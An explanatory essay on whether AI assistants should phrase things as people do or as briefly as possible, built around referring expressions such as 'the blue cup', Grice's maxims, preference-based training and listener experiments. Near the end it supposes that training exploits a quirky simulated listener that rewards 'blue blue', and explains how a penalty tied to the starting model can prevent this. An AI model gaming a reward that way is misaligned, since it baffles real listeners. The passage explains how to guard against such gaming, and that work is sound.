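# Should AI assistants talk like people or communicate as efficiently as possible?

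## What is being compared: human habits, brevity and listener success

Developers shape how an AI assistant talks by choosing which outputs to reward during training, and human speech is the obvious model to copy. But people often say more than a listener strictly needs. Some of the extra words help the listener, and some seem only to save the speaker trouble. A developer could reward an assistant for talking the way people do, for saying the least that will suffice, for pleasing whoever judges its answers, or for getting a listener to the right result quickly. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from one narrow task, in which a speaker names one object among several and an experimenter counts the words and checks whether the listener found the object.

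### The cup on the table

Suppose a table holds a blue cup, a blue bowl, a white bowl and three white plates, and someone asks a companion to pass the cup. "The cup" is enough, since there is only one, but many people would say "the blue cup".

Each of these phrases is a referring expression, a phrase that a speaker uses to pick out one thing for a listener. That thing is the referent, and the other five things on the table are distractors, which the listener could confuse with it. A minimal description is the smallest set of properties that fits the referent and nothing else in view. Here "the cup" is minimal, because being a cup rules out all five distractors, while being blue leaves the blue bowl. "The blue cup" is overspecified, or overinformative. *Computational Models of Referring* (van Deemter, 2016) defines this as including a property that the speaker could drop without making it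 unclear which thing she meant. If a red cup is added to the table, "the cup" becomes underspecified, since it no longer identifies the referent, and "the blue cup" becomes the minimal description.

Whether a phrase is too long also depends on how one counts. van Deemter asks, without settling the question, whether "the unmarried male" is longer than "the bachelor" because it names two properties, or contains less because a bachelor must also be adult. Dropping every surplus property also does not always produce the shortest description. In his example of seven dogs, "hairy", "black" and "mongrel" together single out one dog, and the speaker cannot drop any of the three, but "black" and "outdoor" single out the same dog with only two. Algorithms that look for short descriptions differ in how they handle such cases.

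Speakers in experiments often overspecify, though the rates vary widely. Davies and Katsos's *Reference and Informativeness as cognitive processes in verbal communication* reviews studies in which adults described one item in a display, with overspecification rates from 0 to about 60 per cent. In one experiment it cites, by Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, speakers added an unnecessary modifier in about a third of the cases where the display held only one object of its kind. The unnecessary detail is usually colour. Pechmann found in 1989 that 21 per cent of adults' expressions were overspecified, and colour was the extra property in 98 per cent of those. Overspecification also varies with the other items in the display. Carbary and Tanenhaus recorded a rate of 11 per cent when the target shared no property with the other items, and 25 per cent when it shared one, as a striped cat does with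 a striped shirt.

Speakers also adapt to the person, or machine, they are talking to. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reports three experiments in which people wrote phrases like "the blue square" when the screen showed only one square, and did so more often when their partner's own descriptions contained surplus words. The experiments detected no difference in this adaptation between human and computer partners. In one experiment, however, people used more surplus words overall with the computer. A developer who wants an assistant to say "what a person would say" therefore still has to decide which person is speaking and who is listening.

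### Grice's maxims

Discussions of the idea that a speaker should say enough and no more usually start with the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed a Cooperative Principle, which holds that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at each stage. He grouped its maxims into four categories. Under Quality, speakers should try to say what is true, and should not assert what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant. Under Manner, they should be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity. Under Quantity, they should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. Grice gave the example of someone helping to mend a car, who should hand over four screws if the job needs four, rather than two or six.

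Asking for "the cup" when the table has two cups gives too little information. Asking for "the blue cup" when it has only one seems to give too much. Grice was less sure about the second case. He called the second half of his maxim of Quantity, which tells speakers not to give more information than is needed, disputable. Saying too much might not be a breach of cooperation but "merely a waste of time", and he suspected that the maxim of relevance would have the same effect. But he also noted that extra information can raise side issues, and that hearers may look for a point in it when it has none. Someone who hears "the blue cup" might wonder where the other cup is. An inference like this, drawn from how a speaker put something rather than from the meaning of the words, is called a conversational implicature. Van Deemter thinks the inference would be misguided in such cases. It assumes that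 the speaker departed from the maxims on purpose, but a speaker who never worked out the minimum needed did not.

The maxims can conflict, too. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the case of a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say something without enough evidence for it. The entry also ties Grice's account to exchanges in which the parties knowingly share a goal. Grice wrote his maxims as if that goal were a maximally effective exchange of information, but he admitted that this was too narrow, since people also talk to influence or direct what others do. His maxims are therefore weaker support for brevity than they first appear, because how much a speaker is required to say depends on the purpose of the exchange.

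### How training shapes an assistant's wording

An AI assistant is built on a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. It can then continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers use three main methods of further training to turn such a model into an assistant.

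One is to learn from demonstrations, that is, from examples of good responses. For a prompt x and a demonstrated response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of the response,

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

averaged over all the demonstrations. Suppose 100 people describe the cup on the table, and 30 of them write "the blue cup" while 70 write "the cup". If the model gives probability p to the longer phrase and 1 − p to the shorter, the average is 0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms this comes to −0.76 at p = 0.1, −0.69 at p = 0.5, and −0.61, the highest value it can reach, at p = 0.3. The best imitator uses the colour word exactly as often as the people did. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the word was of use to anyone.

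Developers can also learn from preference pairs. A pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge has marked as better. From many such pairs developers usually train a reward model, a model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

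P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If "the blue cup" scores 1.2 and "the cup" scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that a judge prefers "the blue cup". Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.37 if the judge chose "the blue cup" and 1.17 if she chose "the cup", so a less probable choice changes the scores more. If 75 of 100 judges prefer "the blue cup", the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.10.

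The assistant then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike imitation, this pushes the assistant towards saying "the blue cup" every time if that phrase scores higher, even though a quarter of the judges preferred the other one. Lambert describes the reward model as a proxy for what people want, and developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the starting model so that training does not exploit the proxy's errors. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and learn directly from the pairs.

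Developers can use reinforcement learning when a program can check the outcome. In the simplest version, a correct answer to a sum, or code that passes its tests, gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. In the cup example, the reward would depend on whether a listener picks up the right thing, perhaps with a deduction for every second she takes.

Training on thousands of live listeners is slow, so researchers may use a simulated listener, a model that stands in for a human one. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes training a model to name objects in images, using a simulated listener that drew on estimates of human gaze. One version of the training cut the average description from 15.4 words to 4.0. Another raised the success rate of human listeners by 4.8 percentage points. In a sample of 50 examples, the researchers found less redundancy but also more ambiguous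 expressions. The original descriptions were far longer than "the blue cup" and had plenty to cut, so the result is not evidence that a listener-based reward will always favour the shorter phrase.

None of these methods determines the goal of training. A developer could ask people to write the shortest phrase that works and use their phrases as demonstrations. She could also time how quickly listeners respond to two phrases and mark the one with the faster response as better, which would produce preference pairs without asking anyone which phrase they prefer.

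### Four targets, two phrases

Researchers who write programs to generate referring expressions faced this choice well before there were AI assistants. By van Deemter's account, they were once content with "felicitous" output and did not say clearly what that meant. Later, some tried to predict what a speaker would most likely say, and others tried to find the expression most useful to a hearer. Van Deemter considers usefulness to hearers more relevant to practical applications. He compares the difference to chess, where it is easier to make a program that plays strongly than one that plays strongly in a human style. People differ in ability and inclination, so "like a human" is not yet a well-defined goal. In its most radical version, the goal is only to match human speakers, whether or not they manage to single out the referent.

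Two further aims belong beside these, the shortest phrase that suffices and the phrase that a rater prefers. To see how the four compare, take the original table and two variations on it. In one, the table holds forty pieces of crockery, most of them white, and the single cup is hard to spot among the bowls. In the other, the original table gains a red cup. The labels for "the cup" and "the blue cup" might then look like this:

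| Target | Six things, one cup | Forty things, one cup | Red cup added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-typical | Both, say 70 to 30 in favour of "the cup" | Both, with a larger share for "the blue cup" | "The blue cup" about nine times in ten |
| Shortest sufficient | "The cup" | "The cup" | "The blue cup" |
| Preferred by a rater | Probably "the blue cup" | Probably "the blue cup" | "The blue cup" |
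| Most useful to a listener | "The cup", by a little | "The blue cup" | "The blue cup" |

The 70 and 30 are invented figures from the demonstration example, but some of the other entries have evidence behind them. Davies and Katsos report that overspecification is more common in complex displays, and that speakers in Carbary and Tanenhaus's experiment added a modifier 90 per cent of the time when there was another object of the same kind as the target. A faithful imitator would presumably also omit the modifier as often as people do. For listeners, van Deemter cites an experiment in which people took longer over "look at the red star" than "look at the star" when there was only one star. But Mangold and Pobel found that an extra property shortened the search when it was easier to see than the property the listener needed.

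The rater's entries are the least certain. Lambert observes that average users often like longer answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. That observation is about whole chatbot answers, and applying it to a single adjective is a guess. A rater told to value concision might well choose "the cup".

The four targets nearly coincide when there are two cups on the table, so a developer could use any of them. They differ on the crowded table. "The cup" fits only one thing there, so a developer who rewards brevity would score it above "the blue cup." But a listener who has to scan forty pieces of crockery will probably find the cup sooner if she can look for something blue, so a developer who rewards quick success would prefer the longer phrase. The rater may agree with the listener, but she is reading two phrases on a screen, not looking for a cup. She would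 like the longer phrase just as much on the small table, where the extra word doesn't help.

Even the phrase that works best for the listener depends on how success is measured. If the reward is 1 for picking up the right cup and 0 otherwise, with no time limit, both phrases earn 1 on the crowded table, so training won't favour either.

Calling an utterance "optimal" is meaningful only if we specify its goal and what it should minimize. That could be the speaker's effort in planning and saying it, or the listener's effort in hearing or reading it and acting on it. Suppose the word "blue" takes a third of a second to say and saves the listener a full second of searching. If only the speaker's effort counts, "the cup" is optimal. If we count the time from the start of the request until the listener is holding the cup, "the blue cup" is faster by two-thirds of a second. Mistakes matter too,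 and van Deemter suggests that speakers may accept the small but certain effort of an extra word to avoid a small chance of a serious misunderstanding.

Which words are surplus can depend on the speaker's goal. In "Don't sit at the newly painted table", an example that van Deemter takes from the computational linguists Dale and Reiter, "newly painted" may help to identify the table, but it also explains the advice. Maes, Arts and Noordman, in a study that Davies and Katsos review, found more overspecification when speakers were teaching a long-term skill than when the hearer had to carry out an action only once. For example, the word "blue" is surplus for someone who needs a cup only now, but useful if they must fetch the same cup again tomorrow, when there may be three on the table.

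## The case for saying only what is needed

Someone asking once for the only cup on a table has a simple reason to leave out the word "blue." It takes time to say and hear, and the listener would find the cup without it. Advocates of brevity apply the same reasoning to everything an assistant writes. They argue that because a longer answer takes more of the reader's time, it should include only the words she needs.

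This standard doesn't depend on how people talk. If speakers say "the blue cup" out of habit, a machine need not do the same. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) recommended a method modelled on human speakers, but they granted that nothing is wrong in principle with a system that optimises its wording more than people do. They questioned whether the extra optimisation is worth the effort.

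### What extra words cost

Chatbots often write far more than the question calls for. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts that need only a short reply. For each they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. Some prompts ask for a single fact and others for one line of code. The rest are so vague (a bare "help", or a row of dots) that the best reply is a brief question or acknowledgement. They counted the characters that each of 76 models wrote beyond the minimal answer, took the median for each kind of prompt, and averaged the three medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, did best with about 23 surplus characters. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, came ninth with about 87. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

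Extra text also uses energy and costs money, since providers usually charge by the token. For the user, the main drawback is lost time, and even one unnecessary adjective can slow people down, as it did in the experiment with the red star.

A short answer is also easier to check. When Borisov and colleagues asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Jupiter". Three newer models added its diameter and comparisons with other planets. The additions were correct, but a careful reader would have to verify several claims instead of one.

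Extra detail can mislead even when it is true, as Grice noted. In Dale and Reiter's example, someone told to "sit by the brown wooden table" in a room with one table may conclude that the colour and the wood matter. Longer answers can also make readers more confident than they should be. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 115 words for one of the models), some with a short one (34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, people gave a right answer more credence than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations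 and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%.

Unlike padding, however, explanations can help. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with a model's help. When the model was right, they answered 78.2 per cent of questions correctly if it gave an explanation and 67.2 per cent if it did not. When the model was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy because they trusted the wrong answer more. These results support leaving out explanations only where the model is likely to be wrong.

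Scoring surplus characters has weaknesses too. Borisov and colleagues acknowledge that their minimal answers depend partly on judgement. They also did not score correctness, because they considered the factual and coding prompts too easy for models to get wrong. A wrong answer such as "Saturn" would therefore get a perfect score for brevity.

### Finding the shortest description

A "sufficient" description of an object on a table can be defined exactly. By Dale and Reiter's definition, every property in the description must be true of the intended object, and every other object must lack at least one of those properties. A program with a list of the objects and their properties can check both conditions without data on what people say.

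Many descriptions may pass this test. Dale's Full Brevity procedure chooses one with as few properties as possible. It tries every single property of the referent, then every pair, then every set of three, and stops at the first description that works. Suppose the table holds these five things, and the speaker wants A:

| Object | Type | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cup | blue | large |
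| B | cup | white | small |
| C | cup | blue | small |
| D | bowl | blue | large |
| E | plate | white | large |

No single property is enough to identify A. "Cup" also fits B and C, "blue" also fits C and D, and "large" also fits D and E. "Blue" and "cup" together still fit C, but "large" and "cup" together fit only A, so the procedure stops there and produces "the large cup".

Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm is much simpler. It goes through the attributes in a fixed order of preference, which the developer sets in advance for the kind of objects involved. It adds a property if that property rules out at least one distractor still in play, and it stops when none remain. It never goes back to remove anything. With the order type, colour, size, it runs as follows:

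1. "Cup" rules out D and E, so it goes in. B and C remain.
2. "Blue" rules out B, so it goes in. C remains.
3. "Large" rules out C, so it goes in, and the algorithm stops.

The result is "the large blue cup". The algorithm added "blue" in step 2 to rule out B, but "large" rules out both B and C, so "blue" is redundant. If the algorithm had considered size before colour, it would have stopped at "the large cup". Order also affects the result for the table in the previous section, which has a blue cup, a blue bowl, a white bowl and three white plates. If colour comes first, "blue" rules out four of the five distractors and "cup" rules out the blue bowl, which gives "the blue cup". Starting with type gives "the cup", because that word rules out all five.

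The order can make a description much longer than necessary. In van Deemter's example of the seven dogs, "black" and "outdoor" are enough to single out one dog, but a different order produces a description with four properties: a hairy black dog with a tail, who sleeps outdoors.

Dale and Reiter knew that their algorithm would produce unnecessary words. They accepted this because the algorithm is fast and because people seem to do something similar, starting to speak before they have looked at everything in view.

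### Why the minimum is hard to find

Full Brevity needs few checks on a small table, but the number grows quickly. If the referent has n known properties and the shortest description uses k of them, an exhaustive search may have to check

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)

descriptions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties out of n. For the table above, n is 3 and k is 2, so there are at most 3 + 3 = 6. With ten properties and a shortest description of three, there are 175. With twenty and four there are over 6,000, and with fifty and five over two million.

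A better search method would not fully remove the difficulty. Each property rules out some distractors, and the task is to find the smallest collection of properties that together rule out all of them. This is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly could be adapted to do the same for many other problems that have no known fast solution.

A natural shortcut is to pick the most useful property at each step. Dale, in *Cooking Up Referring Expressions*, did this in EPICURE, a program that wrote recipes. He scored each property by its discriminatory power,

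F = (N − n) / (N − 1),

where N is now the number of objects in view and n the number that have the property. A property that only the referent has scores 1, and a property that everything has scores 0. Dale presented this as a way to find a minimal description, but Reiter later pointed out that it can miss.

Dale and Reiter give an example in which a program has to identify one of seven cups, which is large, red and plastic. "Plastic" rules out four of the other six cups, while "large" and "red" rule out three each, so the program picks "plastic" first. That leaves a small red plastic cup and a large blue plastic one to rule out, so the program has to add both "large" and "red". The result is "the large red plastic cup", although "the large red cup" would have been enough.

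Van Deemter doubts that this complexity matters much in practice. Real descriptions contain a limited number of properties, and once k has a ceiling, the running time of Full Brevity no longer grows exponentially. Always taking the most discriminating property is also fast by the usual standards, so speed alone is not a strong reason to prefer the Incremental Algorithm. That algorithm also needs a good order of preference, which can be difficult for a developer to find, and the comparison of running times leaves this work out. A modern computer can check two million short descriptions in seconds, so someone preparing training data for scenes like these could search for the shortest one. The complexity argument is therefore a weak objection to brevity as a training target. A more serious question is whether the shortest description is worth having.

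### Short descriptions that are slow to use

Suppose A is the only thing on the table with a maker's mark under its base. Full Brevity would succeed in its first round, with a single property, and produce something like "the marked one". But the listener may have to pick up all five pieces to find it.

Dale and Reiter therefore add a third condition to their definition: the listener must know, or easily perceive, that the description fits the referent and none of the distractors. In their view, a system shouldn't identify a machine part by its manufacturer if the listener would have to disassemble the part to check. They also cite an example from the computer scientist Douglas Appelt, in which a passenger tells a stranger on a bus to get off one stop before she does. Her description fits exactly one stop, but the stranger can't tell which one in time to get off there.

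Two phrases of equal length can differ in how easily people understand them, and counting words or properties would not show this difference. Dale and Reiter looked at a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture from written instructions. In many cases where the instructions mentioned "the lag screw", one person had to explain to the other that this meant the long screw.

The third condition is a large concession, because a program can no longer judge brevity from a list of objects and properties alone. It also needs information about what a particular listener can see and understand. Sorting properties into perceptible and imperceptible is also too coarse. The listener has to compare the cups to find the large one, but she may notice a blue one at a glance. If so, "the large blue cup" could be quicker to act on than the minimal "the large cup".

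### Length is not information

A word count also doesn't distinguish words that add information from words that only repeat it. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) tested this in *When More Words Say Less* using 5,000 photographs from a standard collection, each with five human-written captions. They compared four kinds of description, three of them written by GPT-4o-mini.

To measure how specific a description was, the researchers used a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They scored each description against all 5,000 images and ranked the images by score. If the description's own image comes first, the description singles it out. If many other images fit as well or better, the description is vague. The average ranks were:

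| Description | How it was made | Average rank of the right image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One caption written by a person | 26.8 |
| Padded | The original, reworded at greater length with no new information | 34.2 |
| Information-rich | All five human captions combined into one | 12.2 |
| Model-written | The model's own description of the image | 7.9 |

One original caption mentions three girls playing a video game together. The padded version begins "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls", while the information-rich one adds that they are young, sitting next to each other and using Nintendo Wii controllers with wheels. Padding made descriptions slightly worse at singling out the image, but that loss may be an artefact, since the scoring model had probably seen the original captions during training. The gap between the padded and information-rich versions is less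 likely to be an artefact, because it remained at about 21 places after the researchers allowed for length.

Thirty participants chose which of two descriptions they would rather receive if they could not see the image. They favoured the information-rich version over a padded one of similar length and over the original. The instructions had warned them that a long description may contain less information than a short one, so raters without that warning might be more easily impressed by padding.

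Kapur and colleagues then asked the model for shorter descriptions in different ways. Telling it to be as concise as possible improved the average rank by about two places compared with its unrestricted descriptions. Limiting it to 200 characters produced an average rank about ten places worse than asking for concision, even after allowing for length. The researchers suggest that a hard limit may cut material arbitrarily, while a request for concision lets the model select what to keep. But a request for concision did not always produce a short description, and one of a living room ran to nearly a hundred words.

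These results count against padding, but also against a reward based on length alone, which would score a padded description and an information-rich one of the same length equally. Rewarding specificity instead would give credit for details the reader doesn't need. "The small red chair" is more specific than "the red chair", but neither adjective is needed in a room with one chair. Kapur and colleagues note that their measure ignores relevance, so mentioning a house with a red roof in the background could raise a description's score even if the reader has no interest in it.

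### Words that do no work

Only a weaker version of the brevity view remains. In *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter distinguish a ban on all unnecessary words from advice not to go out of one's way to add information nobody needs. They prefer the advice, and summarise Grice's maxims for a language-generating system as "Don't include elements that don't do anything". They think a description need not be minimal as long as each part serves some purpose.

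A developer could use this to penalize a word only if removing it would leave the listener no worse off. "In the current situation" would be penalized, and so would "blue" on the small table with one cup. "Blue" would not be penalized on the table with forty pieces of crockery if it helped the listener find the cup sooner, nor would "newly painted" if it kept someone's elbows off the table. To apply the penalty, however, the developer has to find out what the listener does with and without the word, and she can't learn that from a list of objects and properties.

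## The case for imitating human speakers

A developer who trains a model to imitate people doesn't have to work out how each word helps a listener. People get feedback on their wording all their lives, because listeners who misunderstand ask again or make a mistake. If people's habits have adjusted to this feedback, a model that learns to talk as they do will pick up the adjustments, including any that nobody has noticed. Advocates of imitation can also argue that listeners interpret words based on what people usually say, and that a model that stays close to human language has less room to go wrong when its developer rewards the wrong behavior.

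### Habits that nobody wrote down

People mention unusual features more than usual ones. They are more likely to say "purple carrot" than "orange carrot", to use an example from Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky's *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*. Dale's Full Brevity procedure would produce "the carrot" for either one if no other carrot were in view. But a listener who hears "carrot" presumably looks for something orange, so "purple" may help her find a purple one faster.

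Kreiss and Degen, in *Production Expectations Modulate Contrastive Inference*, measured this habit in a reference game, in which a speaker describes one object and a listener tries to pick it out. They analysed 112 pairs of players, who saw the same four objects and communicated by chat. Speakers named the colour more often when it was unusual for the object, as with an orange banana. They also named it far more often when the display held another object of the same kind in a different colour, and they named it every time when both conditions held.

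A programmer could turn these findings into rules, and an older project gives some idea of how well that approach works. In *Controlling Redundancy in Referring Expressions*, Viethen, Dale and colleagues adjusted a program to reproduce the redundancy in human descriptions. The program represents a scene as a graph, with each object as a node and each of its properties as a labelled loop on that node. A description is a piece of this graph, and it identifies the referent if it matches only one place in the graph. Each property is assigned a number, and the program searches for the identifying description with the lowest total.

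Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm ranks preferences in a fixed order, but costs can also show how strong each preference is. Suppose "the friendly poodle" and "the small white one" both identify a dog. If "poodle" costs 1, "white" and "small" cost 11 each, and "friendly" costs 12, the first description is preferred because it has the lower total cost, 13 compared with 22. If "white" costs only 2 and "small" 3, the second is preferred, with a total of 5 compared with 13.

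If every property has a cost above zero, the program never returns a redundant one, because adding "blue" to a description that already works raises the total cost. Viethen and colleagues therefore set the cost to zero for the properties that speakers most often included unnecessarily, which were colour for furniture, and beards and glasses for people. "The front-facing desk" and "the blue front-facing desk" then have the same total cost, and the program returns whichever it finds first. To get the colour included, the researchers also had to make the program check the zero-cost properties first.

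They based other costs on descriptions that people had typed for pictures of furniture and photographs of people. A property's cost was about −10 log₂ P, where P is the share of cases in which people mentioned the property when the object had it. Colour, which they mentioned 88 per cent of the time, would have a cost of 2 on this scale, and size, at 36 per cent, had a cost of 15.

To compare the program's descriptions with people's, the researchers used the Dice score. For two sets of properties A and B, this is

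2 × (number of properties in both) / (number in A + number in B).

If a person wrote "the small blue fan" and the program produced "the small fan", the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The average scores on descriptions that the researchers had held back were:

| How the program set its costs | Furniture | People |
|---|---|---|
| Every property costs 1 | 0.597 | 0.569 |
| Costs based on how often people used each property | 0.669 | 0.625 |
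| The same, with the favourite properties free | 0.775 | 0.689 |
| Favourites free, all others 1 or 2 | 0.796 | 0.639 |

The method in the first row amounts to looking for the shortest description. For furniture, it matched a person's choice of properties exactly in 12.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the method in the last row. When the program considered properties in random order, the furniture score in the last row fell to 0.757.

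Viethen and colleagues point out that fixed costs cannot capture every regularity. For example, people mention the colour of someone's hair only if he has hair, and the program could not make one choice depend on the other. A model that learns from whole descriptions could pick this up without anyone specifying it. But a high Dice score shows only that a description resembles what people wrote. The researchers acknowledge that copying a collection of descriptions also copies its flaws, and they did not test whether the redundant words helped anyone find the desk.

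### What a purely communicative model left out

*Sketching With Your Voice* (Caren, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) compared models that imitated sounds with a simulated human voice and differed in how much of human communication they took into account. The simplest model matched the acoustic features of the target sound. For a speeding motorboat it produced "shhhhh", because the splash of the water is the loudest part. People tend to imitate the engine instead, with something like "woh-woh-woh", because a hiss could also be wind or leaves.

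A second model handled this by considering the listener. It favoured whichever utterance gave a simulated listener the best chance of guessing the right sound. If P(r | u) is the probability that this listener guesses sound r on hearing utterance u, the model chose u with a probability proportional to

e^(β × P(r | u)),

where a larger β makes it favour the best utterance more strongly. The full model replaced P(r | u) with V − c. The term c is the cost of producing the utterance, which is high for sounds that change rapidly, or are very loud, very high or very low. The term V gives partial credit for near misses. If the target is a jackhammer, a listener who guesses a drill earns the speaker more than one who guesses a tiger. The full model thus added both the speaker's effort and a tolerance for approximate understanding, and the study did not test the two separately.

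Sixty participants heard 16 sounds, each followed by two imitations, and chose the one they thought matched better. They preferred the full model's imitations to those of the purely communicative model, but had no significant preference between the communicative model and the simplest one. The full model's imitations were also the most like people's. The simplest model accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in phonetic features, such as open vowels, across 256 human imitations, compared with about 65 per cent for the communicative model and 81 per cent for the full model.

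An advocate of imitation can take this as a warning against making communicative success the only goal, at least when a simulated listener defines success. The model built for that goal alone left out something that people cared about. Even with the full model, participants chose recordings of real people over the model's imitations about three times in four. Some of the remaining gap came from convention. People often imitate a heartbeat as "ba-boom", while the full model produced "thup-thup", which is closer to the actual sound. Reasoning about acoustics would not lead to "ba-boom", but a model that learned from recordings of people would pick it up.

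The study is weaker support for training on human data in general, because the full model came this close to human behaviour without any. Its designers worked out what was missing and added it. The participants also already knew the target sound and were judging resemblance, so their judgements do not show whether a listener who did not know the sound would identify a jackhammer more often from the full model's version.

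### What listeners read into a choice of words

Human usage also matters because listeners expect it. In a 1999 experiment by Julie Sedivy and colleagues, people saw a tall glass, a tall pitcher, a key and a fourth object, and heard an instruction that mentioned "the tall glass". They looked at the tall glass sooner if the fourth object was a short glass than if it was a file folder, as Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) recount in *Information Integration in Modulation of Pragmatic Inferences During Online Language Comprehension*. The word "tall" fits the pitcher too, but a speaker has little reason to say it about the only pitcher, so a listener who hears it can guess that the next word will be "glass". Psychologists call this guess a contrastive inference.

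Kreiss and Degen explain the inference with Bayes' rule. A listener who has heard "Click on the yellow" assigns each object a probability

P(object | "yellow") ∝ P("yellow" | object) × P(object),

where P("yellow" | object) is how likely she thinks a speaker is to use the word for that object. Suppose the display holds a yellow banana, an orange banana and a yellow corncob. In Kreiss and Degen's illustration, a speaker would say "yellow" 90 per cent of the time for the banana, to distinguish it from the orange one, and 10 per cent of the time for the corncob. If the listener had no prior preference, the banana now has a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If a yellow strawberry replaces the corncob, speakers are more likely to mention its odd colour, say 60 per cent of the time, and the banana's probability drops to 0.6.

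To test this, they showed 211 people such instructions a piece at a time and asked them to choose an object before seeing the noun. The researchers predicted the choices from how often the speakers in the chat game had used each colour word. The predictions correlated with the actual choices at 0.91, although people's preferences were less extreme than predicted.

An assistant that names the colour of everything would say "yellow" for both the banana and the corncob, so the word wouldn't indicate which one it meant. A listener with ordinary expectations would still favour the banana at nine to one. Whenever the assistant meant the corncob, she would probably look at the wrong thing until she heard the noun. This is the main difficulty with designing a more efficient way of speaking without telling the listeners.

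The risk depends on the word. People often name colours unnecessarily, so a colour word is a weaker sign of a contrast than a size word. Bergey and Yurovsky (2021), in *Listeners use descriptive contrast to disambiguate novel referents*, showed this with invented fruits. When people who had never seen a dax were told to "find the small dax", they chose a small fruit next to a larger one of the same shape more often than a small fruit of a unique shape. When told to find "the red dax", they showed no reliable preference.

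Colour words did affect what people believed about a kind of fruit. In a second experiment, one alien asked another for a fruit, and participants then estimated how common its colour or size was among fruits of that kind. Their estimates were about 12 points lower, on a 0-to-100 scale, when the request mentioned that feature. A needless adjective can therefore mislead someone learning about an unfamiliar thing, though "the blue cup" may do no harm to someone who knows cups.

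Whole sentences can have the same effect. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, wrote 24 short stories about everyday routines. In one, Susan tells a roommate: "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers already assume that shoppers pay, so the second sentence seems pointless unless John usually doesn't. Participants rated how often John pays on a scale from "never" (0) to "always" (100). Some had read the remark and others had read the story only up to that point. The researchers ran three versions with 700 people each, which differed only in how Susan phrased the remark:

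| Form of the remark | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in an exclamation mark | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| Starting "Oh yeah, and" | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| Plain sentence with a full stop | 85.6 | 80.3 |

The drop was specific to needless remarks. In the story where John was usually broke and didn't pay, the version with the exclamation mark barely changed the rating (48.0 to 45.7). Ratings of how often he buys apples also didn't fall when Susan said that he had got some. The plain sentence had a much smaller effect than the emphatic ones, perhaps because readers took it as a comment with no particular point. If so, an assistant that states the obvious plainly would mislead less than one that states it emphatically. The ratings don't show what readers were thinking, though, and *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* notes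 that the earlier studies never asked them.

Listeners could in principle learn that a speaker's extra words mean nothing, but this takes a lot of evidence. Ryskin and colleagues first gave people 12 rounds in which a speaker used size words needlessly, such as "the small circle" when there was only one circle. This did not measurably change how listeners interpreted her size words afterwards. They then ran an experiment of 300 rounds in which 93 per cent of one speaker's instructions said too much or too little. Having a contrasting object in view still helped listeners, but only about a quarter as much as with a normal speaker.

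In a further experiment, Ryskin and colleagues also told listeners that the speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems. They say a smaller inference persisted even then, but their estimates put the remaining effect at about zero. The two experiments are only loosely comparable because their participants came from different universities. Still, the comparison suggests that telling users how the assistant talks could be an easier alternative to imitating people.

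### Protection against a badly chosen reward

Suppose a developer rewards an assistant when a simulated listener picks the right cup, and the simulated listener responds best to "blue blue" because of a quirk in its training. Every ordinary phrase scores 0.9 and "blue blue" scores 1. Without any other constraint, training will push the assistant towards saying "blue blue" every time, which will baffle human listeners.

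If the starting model talks like a person, the usual penalty for straying from it can prevent this. The penalty is a constant λ times the average of log(new probability / old probability), where the old probabilities are the starting model's. The best policy under this penalty gives each phrase

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / λ).

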